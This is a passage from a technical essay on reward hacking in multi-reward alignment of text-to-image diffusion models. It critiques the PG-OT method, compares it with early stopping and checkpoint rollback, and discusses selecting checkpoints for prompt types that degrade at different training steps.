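Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, object that early stopping halts training before collapse but does not address the cause of reward hacking. They observe that different prompts have different reward ceilings. A good picture of one subject may score 0.8, while an equally good picture of another can't score above 0.6. If training keeps pushing both scores up, then once the second reaches its ceiling, the model can raise it further only by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

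They blame the use of one global target for all prompts, and write the usual loss as C − Σ w_k R_k(x), where C is that target and the R_k are the reward scores. This isn't convincing as stated, because C is a constant. It disappears from the gradient, so training makes the same updates whatever its value. The real problem in their account is that the loss doesn't cap the reward for each prompt, so a higher score keeps lowering the loss even after the model has produced the best acceptable image.

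Clark and colleagues treat reward hacking as a sign of flaws in the reward model. Jena and colleagues argue that maximizing expected reward leads to collapse whatever the reward model. A ceiling for each prompt could reduce both problems, but it wouldn't make a faulty reward model accurate.

PG-OT, a method proposed by Ba and colleagues, first generates 50 images for every training prompt and scores them with four reward models. It keeps the Pareto front for each prompt, which here means the images for which no other image scores at least as high on all four models and higher on at least one. Training then moves the scores of worse images toward that front, using optimal transport to match them at the lowest total transport cost. An image whose scores reach the front no longer needs to be moved, so the loss in effect includes a separate stopping point for each prompt.

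PG-OT's training also returned to earlier checkpoints. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o, a vision-language model, checked the images for early signs of collapse. At step 200 it found oversaturation and stripes that it attributed to HPS, a human preference reward, so the program removed HPS and returned to step 100. At step 600 it found damage attributed to the CLIP reward, so the program removed that reward and returned to step 500. At step 800, training moved to a second phase that used the current model's best images as new targets.

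The inspections seem to have helped. With targets fixed in advance and no inspector, 7.35% of images scored better than the base model's on all four reward models, and 7.23% scored worse on all four. With the inspector, the figures were 14.89% and 4.29%. Removing a reward and restoring a checkpoint happened together, so their effects can't be separated in this comparison. Still, even a method designed to address the cause benefited from catching a bad run and returning to an earlier checkpoint.

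Human judges preferred PG-OT's images to those of the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, in 76% of comparisons, and to those of a model trained on a single preference reward, HP, in 61%. This is a fair test of the objection because Ba and colleagues used the best checkpoint from each competing method, although they don't explain how they chose it. They describe 300 prompts, but every win rate they report equals a whole number divided by 93. If the 61% comes from only 93 comparisons, its margin of error is about ten percentage points.

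Early stopping can only choose from the checkpoints that a run produced. If the best of them barely improves on the base model, the trainer needs a better reward or a different training method.

Early stopping requires no retraining, and it works with any method that saves checkpoints, including policy-gradient methods whose rewards have no usable gradient. PG-OT needs differentiable reward models and a set of images prepared in advance for every prompt. Preparing the images took two hours, or about 12% of its training time. A trainer can combine the two by changing the loss to delay the decline and selecting a checkpoint in case it still happens.

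### Prompts that degrade at different times

One checkpoint has to serve every prompt, even if the images for some prompts start to get worse earlier than others. Suppose 60 of the 300 prompts in the first round of the worked example ask for simple drawings. Splitting the same human judgments by prompt type might give these results:

| Training step | Simple drawings (60) | Other prompts (240) | All prompts (300) |
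|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 57.5% | 58% |
| 280 | 50% | 70% | 66% |
| 390 | 35% | 70% | 63% |

The checkpoint at step 280 has the best average across prompts, but judges like its simple drawings no better than the base model's. At step 390, they clearly prefer the base model's drawings, although the fine-tuned model still does well on the other prompts. If the prompt set included more drawings, step 200 would be the better choice.

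Published runs give only indirect evidence that this happens. Ba and colleagues found that rewards varied widely across prompts, with average CLIP scores between 0.14 and 0.30 for three prompts at the same training step. That supports their claim about different ceilings, but it doesn't show when images for each prompt began to get worse. To find out, a trainer would need people to judge images for each type of prompt at several checkpoints.

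The selection set should match the mix of prompts that users are likely to request. The trainer can also set a minimum standard for each important group of prompts, for example by rejecting a checkpoint if judges prefer the base model for more than 55% of simple drawings. With only 60 judgments, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so important groups need larger samples.

If no checkpoint works well for every group of prompts, the trainer can vary the LoRA scale when generating images. Requests for simple drawings might use a scale of 0.4 and other requests 0.8. Clark and colleagues suggest that users could adjust the scale themselves, as they do with guidance strength. Setting the scale automatically requires a reliable way to recognize the type of prompt, and the trainer needs to test each scale separately on fresh images. Because LoRA files are small, the trainer could also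 keep two checkpoints and load the earlier one for drawings.
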